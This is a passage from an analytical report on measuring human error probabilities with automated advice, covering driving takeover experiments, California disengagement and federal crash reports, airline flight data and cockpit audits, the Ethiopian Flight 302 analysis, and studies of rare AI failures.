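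A compliance rate can also change because managers start to reward it. Penda showed clinicians their "left in red" rates and how they ranked among their colleagues. The software judges the written notes, so a clinician could sometimes clear a red result by adding a sentence without treating the patient differently. The reduction in treatment errors was 22% when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the visits and 13% when physicians did. Korom and colleagues raise the related concern that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly.

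An outside analyst would need the cases behind the log to check any of this. For a medication alert, that means the patient's chart, which raises privacy problems. Penda had to remove identifying details before it could share its notes with researchers. For coding agents, the developer has most of the records, and Anthropic published percentages without the number of requests or a sample of them. Even a few hundred randomly chosen requests, with the command, its context and the user's answer, would let others estimate r. Dangerous commands are probably too rare for a sample of that size to estimate a well.

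## Takeover experiments and disengagement reports from automated driving

Drivers of partly automated cars sometimes have only a few seconds to notice that the automation can no longer handle the situation. Well over a hundred experiments, most of them in driving simulators, have measured how quickly people take control. Since 2014, companies that test self-driving cars in California have also had to report when their test drivers took over.

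Both kinds of record use the automation levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over.

### How a takeover experiment works

The participant sits in a simulator, or more rarely a real car, that drives itself until it meets a situation the automation can't handle, such as two crashed cars blocking the lane. In some experiments the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound, a visual signal or a vibration. In others it gives no warning (a silent failure). The researchers measure how long the participant takes to act, and many of them define acting as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal to 10% of its travel. They may also record how hard the participant braked and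 how close the car came to the obstacle.

In a silent failure, the car gives no warning when it should, so a driver who lets it carry on has accepted wrong advice (a). A driver who ignores a takeover request has rejected right advice (r). So has a driver who takes over from a car that was working well, but these experiments seldom measure that.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is still the largest synthesis, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The table shows how much the mean changed when researchers varied one condition within a study.

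| Change | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver holds a device | +1.33 s |
| Driver does a visual task with free hands | +0.29 s |
| Driver has more time available | +1.35 s |
| Car issues a request instead of failing silently | −0.58 s |
| Driver takes over for the second time | −1.00 s |

Distraction slowed drivers mainly when they were holding something. Zhang and colleagues point out that moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the takeover request. Tasks that were only mentally demanding had no clear effect on the mean takeover time.

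People handle a first failure worse because they don't expect it, but 92 of the 129 studies tested the same participants in more than one condition. The overall average takeover time is therefore probably shorter than the time a driver would take when their own car fails for the first time.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a more recent review of 100 articles, finds no single takeover time that suits all situations. In one of its examples, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Older drivers were slower than younger ones in one experiment and about as fast in another.

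Figures from real cars can be quite different. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, less than half the average in Zhang's mostly simulated data. In another study, non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. These differences may come from the drivers and the situations as much as from the simulators.

### Requests and silent failures

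Within the same study, drivers reacted about 0.58 seconds faster when they received a takeover request. Across all 520 averages, however, the mean is lower without a request (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds). Only 34 of the averages come from conditions without a request, and their mean is probably lower because those experiments tended to use Level 2 automation, where participants were already watching the road. The comparison within studies is therefore the better estimate of how much a missing warning slows drivers.

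The start of a silent failure is also harder to identify. If a car drifts slowly out of its lane, the driver may have nothing to notice for the first second or two, so the measured response time depends on whether the researcher counts from the fault or from its first visible sign.

Drivers who never react are a bigger problem because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the published means leave them out. Suppose that 3 of 40 drivers hit the obstacle without touching the controls. The mean would cover only the other 37, yet 3/40, or 0.075, is already an HEP for the task. Such omissions probably matter most for silent failures, where nothing prompts the driver to act, so researchers should always report how many people didn't respond.

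### From response times to an HEP

If an experiment reports only times, an analyst can estimate the HEP as the probability that the response time T exceeds the time available t. Most drivers respond within a few seconds and a few take much longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. With a median m and a standard deviation σ on the logarithmic scale,

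HEP = P(T > t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the median is 2.5 seconds and σ is 0.5. With 5 seconds available, ln(5/2.5)/0.5 is 1.39, and the HEP is 0.083. With 7 seconds, the HEP is 0.020.

The published data give some support for a σ of 0.5. In 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median. In a lognormal distribution this ratio equals exp(σ²/2), so σ would be about 0.48. But σ varies between experiments, and the means and standard deviations that Liang and colleagues list for 28 conditions imply values from about 0.26 to 0.56.

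The driver has less time to respond than the time to the collision, because the car needs distance to stop. A car travelling at 100 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 metres to stop, which it would cover in 2 seconds without braking. If the obstacle is 7 seconds away, the driver has to be braking fully within 5 seconds. The HEP is then at least 0.083, and using the full 7 seconds would underestimate it by a factor of four.

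The same formula converts the effects in the table into error probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of takeover times rises with the mean, so σ can reasonably stay at 0.5 when the mean changes. With 5 seconds available, removing the request delays the takeover by about half a second and roughly doubles the HEP, from 0.083 to about 0.16. A handheld device raises it to about 0.27.

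### Why the slowest drivers matter most

The HEP depends on the few drivers in the tail of the distribution, and a small change in σ has a large effect there. The median in this table is always 2.5 seconds.

| Time available | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| 7 s | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 10 s | 0.000002 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

All three values of σ are realistic, but the estimates differ by a factor of eight with 5 seconds available and by a factor of more than 1,000 with 10 seconds.

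Experiments contain little data on this part of the distribution. Many studies had about 20 participants, which, like the number of Halden crews, is too few to measure a rare failure. If the true probability of taking longer than 7 seconds is 0.020, a study would need about 800 participants to observe 16 drivers that slow.

The slowest drivers may also differ in kind from the rest. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a driver who has fallen asleep, and they warn against using their averages to infer how likely a crash is. Suppose that 1% of drivers don't respond at all and the others follow the lognormal distribution with σ = 0.5. With 10 seconds available, the HEP rises from 0.003 to 0.013, and more time could not bring it below 0.01.

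The distribution also changes with the time available, because people who have more time use it, for example to check their mirrors. Zhang and colleagues quote an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, in which the mean takeover time was 2.05 seconds when drivers had 4 seconds and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. With σ at 0.5, the first mean implies that 0.3% of drivers would need more than 7 seconds, and the second implies 2.8%. The second figure is based on drivers who had 7 seconds, but it may be too high, since some of the slower ones could have hurried if necessary. An analyst should therefore use times measured with about the same deadline as in the real task.

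Giving drivers more time doesn't always help. Liang and colleagues cite a warning that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it, which would raise r.

### A response in time can still be wrong

A driver can react within a second and swerve into the next lane. According to Zhang and colleagues, several studies found fast but dangerous braking or steering when drivers had little time or a high workload. A complete HEP therefore needs a second term:

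HEP = P(late) + P(in time) × P(wrong response, given that it is in time).

If 2% of drivers are late and 5% of the rest do the wrong thing (illustrative figures), the human error probability is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 0.069. An estimate based on time alone would leave out more than two thirds of these errors. Researchers can measure the second term by counting collisions, near misses and lane departures.

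Recordings from ordinary roads also show that danger can continue after the driver has taken over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers with Level 2 systems. It analyses 6,206 of these in detail, leaving out planned manoeuvres such as turns and stops at red lights. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. Some further narrowing is expected when the gap is already closing, but the result means that taking over promptly does not by itself make the situation safe.

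These drivers often acted without any request, so there is no common moment from which to measure their response. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they began to act before the automation switched off. Drivers were also more likely to take over when the car approached the vehicle ahead more aggressively than a model of human braking predicted. Some may have intervened because the approach felt uncomfortable, when the car might have braked by itself a moment later. The recordings can't show how many takeovers were necessary, so r is unknown.

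### What California's disengagement reports contain

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has published companies' reports of these events every year. The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Companies had to report each time a test driver took control because of a technology failure or another concern. The reports leave out Level 2 systems, tests on private roads or in other states, and cars operating under a deployment permit.

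The test drivers differ from ordinary motorists. Under the state's regulations, they are expected to monitor the road, the vehicle and the automation, and to be able to take over immediately. They have to keep watching even in a car whose future owners will be allowed to read while it drives. Their error rate would probably underestimate the error rate of owners who are doing something else.

Most published analyses divide the miles driven by the number of disengagements:

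- Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) gives Waymo's improvement from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement, but calls the statistic messy because different teams report different things.
- Claims Journal (2020) puts Zoox at about 1,700 miles and Apple at about 118.
- Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, calculates that Nuro fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, with 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles.

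Consumer Watchdog considers Nuro's decline a bad sign, but harder routes or more cautious drivers could also cause such a decline. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements, and its drivers will probably miss fewer failures. Disengagements can therefore rise while the HEP falls. The DMV says that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

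On 28 April 2026, California approved regulations that replace these reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine takeovers. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies must instead file monthly reports of test drivers taking over in response to a malfunction that prevented the system from driving reliably. This requirement begins 120 days after the regulations take effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on the day they were approved.

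The new reports should give a better estimate of how often the automation fails. Companies also have to report their monthly mileage, so an analyst can calculate failures per mile, which is the nearest equivalent here to q, the share of advice that is wrong. But each entry contains only the time, place and cause of the failure, not whether the car warned the driver, how long the driver took to respond, or whether the response was good. The rule also covers only failures after which the driver took over, so the reports omit the ones the driver missed.

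### Why crashes divided by disengagements is not an HEP

Missed takeovers become visible mainly when they end in a crash. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes of automated cars under a standing order. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, these include crashes in which the system was on at some point in the preceding 30 seconds and someone died or went to hospital, or which involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian.

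The order has changed several times. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect in June 2025. According to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal Government Announces Less Stringent Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), companies no longer have to report minor autonomous vehicle crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. A fall in reports after that date could simply reflect the new threshold. NHTSA also warns that companies sometimes confused Level 2 systems with more advanced ones in earlier reports.

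In 2026, NHTSA applied to collect the reports for another three years (*Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS) and Level 2 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)*). California's new regulations would keep the June 2025 requirements in force there even if NHTSA withdrew the order.

Dividing the number of crashes by the number of disengagements does not give a valid HEP. This invented example shows what could happen in a million test miles.

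| Event | Number | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Driver takes over as a precaution, no failure | 900 | Disengagement reports |
| System fails, driver takes over in time | 100 | Disengagement reports |
| System fails, driver misses it, no reportable crash | 8 | Neither |
| System fails, driver misses it, reportable crash | 2 | Crash reports |
| Another road user causes a crash | 3 | Crash reports |

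The drivers missed 10 of 110 failures, so the human error probability (HEP) is 0.09. Dividing the 5 crashes by the 1,000 disengagements gives 0.005, which is 18 times too low. California's new reports would leave out the 900 precautionary takeovers, which would raise the result to 5/100, or 0.05. This is closer, partly by luck, because the 3 unrelated crashes offset some of the 8 missed failures that left no record.

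Real data have further mismatches. The federal reports cover the whole country and include customers driving Level 2 cars, whose takeovers California never counted. They also include cars with nobody in the driver's seat, whose crashes can't result from a missed takeover. The system only has to have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a driver may have taken over promptly and then crashed because of a poor manoeuvre. An analyst would have to read the individual reports to separate late takeovers from badly executed ones.

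A better estimate would need continuous recordings from one fleet, and reviewers who look for failures whether or not the driver responded. Wang and Zhou already compare takeovers with stretches of the same drives in which the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead and the automation stayed on. Reviewers could search such stretches for moments when the driver should have intervened and didn't. The missed failures and the successful takeovers would then come from the same drivers, cars and roads, and the analyst could calculate the error rate by dividing the number of missed failures by the total of both.

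## Flight data monitoring and cockpit observation audits

Airlines already collect something close to the continuous recordings that research on automated driving needs. Onboard equipment records the speed, altitude, control movements and autopilot settings of each flight, and analysts review the data afterwards. Many airlines also put trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The pilots in these records are professionals who work with automation every day.

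### What flight data show

In flight data monitoring, software compares data from each flight with limits set by the airline and logs an event whenever a value crosses one. An airline might log every descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet before landing. Analysts then review the events, discard those caused by faulty sensors, and look for patterns across airports, routes and aircraft types. In many programmes, a designated pilot can ask the crew what happened without revealing their names to managers.

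The recorder stores what pilots did with the automation but not what they intended. An autopilot has many modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a fixed rate. If a pilot selects the wrong mode, the data look the same as if the pilot had intended to select it, at least until the aircraft crosses a limit.

| Error | Trace in flight data | What an observer can add |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects the wrong mode | The mode, but not the one the pilot wanted | The crew's surprise or correction |
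| Pilot disconnects the autopilot late | The time of disconnection and the flight path | What the crew was doing until then |
| Crew continues an unstable approach | Speed, descent rate and landing | Whether they discussed going around |
| Pilot enters a wrong route, colleague catches it | Usually nothing | The entry and the correction |
| Crew misunderstands a mode but works it out in time | Nothing | The conversation, if they talk about it |
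| Crew skips the cross-check of a correct entry | Nothing | The omission |

Continuing an unstable approach is the easiest of these errors to turn into a human error probability (HEP). If an aircraft is too fast, too high or not ready to land by a certain height, the rules generally require the crew to go around and try again. Each unstable approach is therefore one opportunity for error, and the data include both the crews who continued and those who went around. In an illustrative case, 30 of 1,000 approaches are unstable and crews continue 24 of them. The HEP is 24/30, or 0.80, although the error occurs in only 24 of 1,000 approaches overall.

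Flight data can also show whether pilots obeyed a collision-avoidance system's command to climb or descend. For most other automation, opportunities for error are harder to identify. The data show exactly when an autopilot disconnected, but somebody has to decide when the pilot should have acted, as with silent failures in cars. Analysts ask crews for their reasons only after an event, so they learn little about mistakes that crews corrected in time.

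### An observer in the cockpit

A Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) supplies some of the missing information. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes it as a programme for managing human error. An observer in the cockpit records threats, which are events outside the crew's control that complicate a flight, such as bad weather, a late runway change or a malfunction. The observer also records errors, which are departures from what the crew or the airline intended, along with who made each one, whether anybody noticed, and what happened as a result.

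The audits grew out of a partnership between the University of Texas and Delta Air Lines that began in 1994. Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, summarise results from more than 4,500 flights at 25 airlines:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Threats per flight | 4.2 |
| Errors per flight | About 3 |
| Flights with at least one error | About 80% |
| Errors that the crew did not notice or did not respond to | About 45% |
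| Errors that led to another error or an unsafe aircraft state | About 25% |

Merritt and Klinect count automation errors, such as dialling in a wrong altitude, as "aircraft handling" errors, together with hand-flying mistakes and wrong flap or radio settings. They count failing to cross-check an automation entry as a procedural error. Handling errors make up about a third of all errors, so the automation errors among them can't exceed that share. Handling errors also account for three quarters of the errors with consequences. These proportions imply that more than half of handling errors had consequences, compared with about one in eight procedural errors. A wrong altitude setting can take the aircraft off its path directly, while a skipped callout usually matters only if something else is wrong.

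The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) gives more specific figures on automation. The working group included regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers, and advised the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In the audit database, crews caught and dealt with 52% of automation errors before they had consequences, and 37% led to another error or an unsafe state. The remaining 11% apparently went uncaught but did no harm. If so, about three quarters of uncaught automation errors (37 of 48) had consequences.

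Errors also cluster on certain flights. With an average of three errors per flight, about 5% of flights would have none by chance, but observers recorded none on 20%. The Flight Safety Foundation reports an average of 2.1 unintentional errors on flights where the crew followed procedures and 3.9 on flights where the crew deliberately departed from them once. So errors on the same flight, like readings by the same radiologist, are not independent.

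### From counts to a rate per opportunity

Merritt and Klinect report enough data on threats to calculate a rate per opportunity. Observers logged about 19,000 threats, and crews mismanaged about a tenth of them, meaning that the threat contributed to a crew error. The threat counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Threat | Number | Share mismanaged | Mismanaged per 1,000 flights |
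|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control, such as a late change | About 4,750 | 0.12 | 127 |
| Bad weather | About 4,750 | 0.11 | 116 |
| Aircraft, such as a malfunction | About 2,470 | 0.13 | 71 |

Merritt and Klinect call air traffic control the most problematic threat because it is both common and often mismanaged. That conclusion is right for an airline planning its training, but a risk analyst needs the share of threats that crews mismanage, which is slightly higher for aircraft threats, at 0.13. This figure is still too broad to use as the human error probability (HEP) for an autopilot fault, because the aircraft category also includes problems the crew knew about before departure, such as a broken thrust reverser.

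Data on errors in using automation usually lack the number of opportunities for error. An audit might record 0.1 wrong mode selections per flight but not the total number of selections, which flight data could supply. Estimating the human error probability (HEP) would therefore require both sources. If pilots select a mode 20 times per flight, the HEP is 0.1/20, or 0.005 (the figures are illustrative).

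### Combining audits with accidents and incident reports

The working group reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 voluntary incident reports from the early 2000s and audit results from 9,155 flights. In more than half of the accidents, pilots were "out of the control loop" and unprepared to take over. In about a quarter of the accidents, they were overconfident in the automation.

These shares are not error rates, because the same things may also happen on flights that end safely. In the audits, observers recorded malfunctions on about 20% of normal flights and bad weather on almost 60%, so finding either in an accident proves little. Failures to cross-check appeared in almost 60% of accidents, more than twice the share in the audits. That suggests a connection, but investigators examine an accident far more closely than an observer can examine a flight, and the group had chosen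 accidents that involved flight path management.

The group also analysed a sample of more than 2,200 observer narratives about flights with especially good or bad use of automation. During descent and landing, observers rated the crew's management of automation poor or marginal on 11.5% of flights, and 46.3% of these ratings involved an adverse consequence, such as a deviation from the intended path. Multiplying the two gives 0.053, or about one flight in 19. For take-off and climb, the figure is 0.0965 × 0.41, or 0.040. These rates are per flight and cover a broad set of problems, some as mild as extra workload.

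During the climb, poor ratings involved the flight management computer, where pilots enter the route, about as often as the choice of mode. But mode problems were twice as likely to have consequences, probably because a wrong mode affects the flight path at once, while crews have time to find a mistake later in the route. Following the standard procedures for calling out and cross-checking modes did not fully protect crews from confusion. Crews that avoided it had thought ahead about what the aircraft would do and discussed it in more detail than the procedures required.

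Voluntary reports, which US pilots can send to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, add the pilot's own account of what happened. They can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar events pilots didn't report. In one set of 734 reports, about 60% involved an error with the flight management computer, but the set came from a search for reports about automation. Such reports can still give early warning of a new problem. Reports of aircraft straying sideways from their route peaked around the end of 2005, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth introduced new departure routes that relied on onboard navigation. The reports declined at about the time the airports withdrew those routes.

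Most of these sources also leave out successes, which an analyst needs for the denominator of an HEP. The group found that only the audits explicitly collected data on what crews did well. *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management, Resilience, and Learning* (Samu and Kiernan, 2025) argues for learning from all operations and states that pilots intervene on about 20% of flights, in part to manage malfunctions. That percentage matches the share of audited flights with malfunctions in the 2013 report, so it may not be independent evidence.

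Much of the follow-up has concerned policy and training. FAA's *Recommendation 16-10*, from an advisory committee on airline training, addresses the 2013 findings on how airlines should manage the flight path. According to AIN's *Don't Let the Autoflight Bring You Down* (2024), voluntary reports show that pilots are still trying to understand the automation while flying, which suggests that the problem persists. The 2013 report remains unusually detailed for a public source, but its audit figures are now at least 13 years old.

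### Observers, coders and confidentiality

Crews may behave differently when someone is watching. Merritt and Klinect say the audits guarantee confidentiality because pilots would otherwise put on an "angel performance". For similar audits of maintenance and ramp work, the FAA says people may change their behaviour at first but return to normal when the observer is a colleague. A pilot on a short flight may not have time to get used to the observer. If crews check more carefully under observation, the audits understate how many errors normally go uncaught. They also understate this number by missing errors that neither the crew nor the observer noticed.

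Observers may also differ in what they record. The archive averages 4.2 threats per flight, with at least one threat on 97% of flights. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that IranAir's first audit averaged 2.19, with at least one threat on 73% of flights. IranAir's routes may have been easier, or its observers may have had a higher threshold for what counted as a threat. It isn't possible to tell which from the published averages. The audit programme includes meetings to check the data, which should catch some inconsistent coding within an airline.

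Ratings depend even more on the observer. The working group could not tell from the narratives why observers had given nearly 40% of the outstanding ratings before take-off. For many of the others, the narratives described crews who had simply followed procedures. The group was concerned that observers had come to see partial compliance as normal. Its own counts also vary. The main text reports mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents, which would be seven of 26, but according to an appendix, the reviewers identified only two.

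Outsiders have difficulty resolving such questions because the data are confidential. Each airline owns its audit data, and the LOSA Collaborative, which runs most audits, can share them only with the airline's permission. The working group could not get broad access to flight data or to the reports that pilots file with their airlines. Some airlines had become reluctant to share these reports after lawyers used some in a lawsuit over an accident. A national programme now pools data from many airlines, but in 2013 the results were available mainly to its members.

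The narratives the group received were split by phase of flight, and with identifying details removed, nobody could match the parts that belonged to the same flight. The group therefore could not tell whether a crew that made a wrong entry at the gate found it during the climb. An airline could avoid this by giving each flight a random code that stays the same in every phase. With the same code in the flight data, analysts could also check how many deviations the observer had missed.

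### Flight 302: an aviation accident with nuclear numbers

*Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* (Jafarli and Al-Douri, 2026) shows how an analyst has to work without such data. It estimates error probabilities for the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in March 2019. The left sensor for the angle of the oncoming air failed, and its reading reached 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor's reading never exceeded 15.3 degrees. The aircraft's MCAS software used only the left sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

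To recover, the crew had to hold the control column, switch off the autopilot and the autothrottle, cut the electric power to the stabiliser, and then trim it by hand. They cut the power as the checklist required, but they had left the autothrottle on, and the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the trim wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

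Jafarli and Al-Douri break this sequence down into possible failures, such as misjudging the situation or acting too late. Their probabilities come from Levine's 2025 extension of Phoenix, a method developed for nuclear human reliability analysis (HRA). The list of possible failures draws on SACADA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's database of operator training. The base probability of holding the control column incorrectly is 0.00029. High stress and poor attention raise it by a factor of 2.8, to 0.0008.

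The paper has no pilot data to support either number. Jafarli and Al-Douri find it reasonable that the two steps the crew carried out successfully have the lowest probabilities. But they had used the accident reports to decide which failures and adverse conditions applied, so this agreement is not an independent test.

The method also multiplies probabilities where several failures must occur together, which is correct only if the failures are independent. On Flight 302, the failure to switch off the autothrottle made the last step, trimming by hand, physically impossible. The probability of failing at that step should therefore depend on whether the crew had reduced speed.

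Flight data could replace at least one of the borrowed numbers. The data show when a bad sensor has caused a false stall warning, because the left and right sensors disagree, and whether the crew switched off the autothrottle. Airlines could pool their records and count how many crews received such a warning and how many of those left the autothrottle on. The counts would come from real flights, though most of the crews would not have had to deal with MCAS as well.

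### From autopilots to learned advice

Jafarli and Al-Douri present their case study as one of people working with AI, but MCAS followed fixed rules, as do most autopilots and flight management systems. Many automation errors in the audits also began when a pilot gave the machine a wrong instruction, which it carried out. The share of automation errors that crews failed to catch in time, 48%, therefore mostly measures how often pilots overlook their own or a colleague's mistake, not how often they accept one made by the machine (a).

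The two rates could differ considerably. A pilot can check a programmed route against the one air traffic control assigned, but the crew may have no equally simple way to check a learned system's diagnosis of an engine fault. The best crews in the audits also avoided confusion by predicting what each mode would do, which is easier with fixed rules than with a system whose failures follow no pattern they know. Even fixed rules take time to learn. In a Boeing survey the working group cites, 62% of pilots said they needed 3 to 12 months of airline flying to feel comfortable with the flight management system. Pilots might never become that comfortable with a learned system that changed every few months.

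Some causes of error probably carry over to AI-assisted decisions. The working group suspected that the equipment's high reliability encourages crews to skip cross-checks, and it found that late changes and time pressure made mistakes more likely. These causes could affect people using any adviser, although the audits can't show how large the effects would be.

The closest equivalent to advice in today's cockpits is "information automation", which calculates or presents information for the pilot to act on. An advisory committee warned the FAA that the complexity of these systems makes it harder for pilots to notice when information is degraded, late or incomplete. In December 2005, a Southwest Airlines jet ran off the end of a runway at Chicago Midway. The pilots had used a laptop to calculate the landing distance and were not fully aware of the assumptions behind its result.

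Flight data from such a landing show where the aircraft touched down and how hard it braked, but they don't normally include the figure on the laptop. If airlines stored that figure and its assumptions, analysts could compare it with the distance the aircraft actually needed and find the cases in which crews had accepted wrong advice. Cases in which crews distrusted the figure and flew to another airport would be harder to judge, because nobody would know whether the landing would have been safe. To estimate how often crews reject correct advice, analysts would have to look at similar aircraft that landed on the same runway at about the same time.

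## Measuring responses to advice failures that are rare

As a machine's advice improves, an analyst can collect less data on *a*, the share of wrong advice that people accept. If 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, 30,000 decisions will include about 30 failures, and a team that makes 50 assisted decisions a day will take 600 days to make that many. Because failures occur by chance, the team would need about 39,500 decisions to be 95% sure of recording at least 30.

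Suppose the team rejects the wrong advice all 30 times. The true value of a may still be well above zero. Its 95% upper bound is the value at which 30 rejections in a row would have a 5% chance:

(1 − a)^30 = 0.05, which gives a = 0.095.

For n failures without an acceptance, the bound is close to 3/n (the rule of three). Lowering it to 0.01 takes 300 failures, or 300,000 decisions. If the team instead accepts 12 of the 30, the estimate is 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.59. The other 29,970 decisions would be enough to measure a right-advice rejection rate (r) of 0.03 to within about 0.002.

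Only some failures are dangerous. The table assumes 1 in 20.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Decisions for 30 failures | Decisions for 30 dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 500 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 600,000 |
| 0.0001% | 30 million | 600 million |

The top and bottom rows come from *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), which contrasts AI engineers, who may be satisfied with 94% correct answers, with nuclear process control, which needs failure rates of around one in a million. No plant would therefore install a system that is wrong often enough to study easily.

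A rough value of a is sometimes good enough. If 0.1% of advice is wrong, accepting that wrong advice can add at most 0.001 to the total error probability, whatever a is. Precision matters when a single accepted failure could cause an accident.

A test in which the advice fails more often would yield more responses to failures, but it would also change the value of a being measured, because people respond differently to a machine that often fails.

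### The first failure after a reliable run

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at detecting its failures if its reliability had been constant than if it had varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both conditions.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested people with just one failure in a 30-minute session. More of them noticed it in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. This was true for a simple task and for a complex task combined with others, but not for the complex task alone.

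Bailey and Scerbo (2007) extended the wait for a single failure to three sessions, during which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand and monitored several displays. Bailey's dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), appears to cover the same work. It reports that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Performance with highly reliable systems kept declining as people gained experience, and people who trusted the automation more monitored it less well. These results concern failures that people had to notice for themselves, so they are most relevant to missed warnings.

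Once a machine has failed, people are better prepared for the next failure. In the driving experiments, the second takeover was on average one second faster than the first. Under the lognormal model used there, if drivers have 5 seconds to respond and 8% respond too late to a second failure, about 22% would respond too late to the first.

An experiment that repeats the failure therefore mostly measures responses to later occurrences. If a is 0.8 for the first failure and 0.3 for each of the next nine (illustrative values), the average is 0.35. For an operator whose system fails once in several years, 0.8 is probably the more accurate estimate.

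### Missing cancers because they are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this in a hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, so half of the cases they saw there showed cancer.

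The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), but this difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists believed they were reading real patients' images, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses there. With only 50 cancers, the 95% interval for the clinical miss rate is wide, from 18% to 45%.

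Cancers that software fails to mark are even rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a 2016 review, gives three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. If software misses one in ten of them, a radiologist will encounter an unmarked cancer about once in 2,900 examinations. In the study by Evans and colleagues, the odds of missing a cancer were about three times as high in the clinic as in the laboratory. If the same ratio applied to missed warnings, an a of 0.40 in a reader study would correspond to almost 0.70 in practice. This estimate is rough because the study varied how common cancer was, not how often advice failed.

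### Experiments that vary the AI's mistakes

Recent experiments have varied the number of AI errors directly, but have often measured opinions of the AI instead of decisions. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looks for people on railway tracks. The average rating was 95 when the AI made no mistakes, 66 when it missed people in plausible ways and 54 when it missed them in implausible ways. The number of images with a mistake also affected the ratings, and this effect depended on whether the misses were plausible.

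*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compares people who have seen the AI make one, three or five errors, on either easy or hard tasks, and measures their use of the AI through bids. The researchers predicted in advance that more errors would reduce use, and that errors on easy tasks instead of hard ones would reduce it at least as much as two more errors would.

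As with the trust scores in the formaldehyde experiment, an analyst can't convert these ratings or bids into a human error rate. But the railway result suggests that researchers who plant errors need to choose the type of error as carefully as the number, because one absurd mistake may make people more suspicious than several believable ones.

Researchers can also look for cases in which the AI is likely to fail naturally. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so observing 30 failures would require only about 48 decisions on such questions. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

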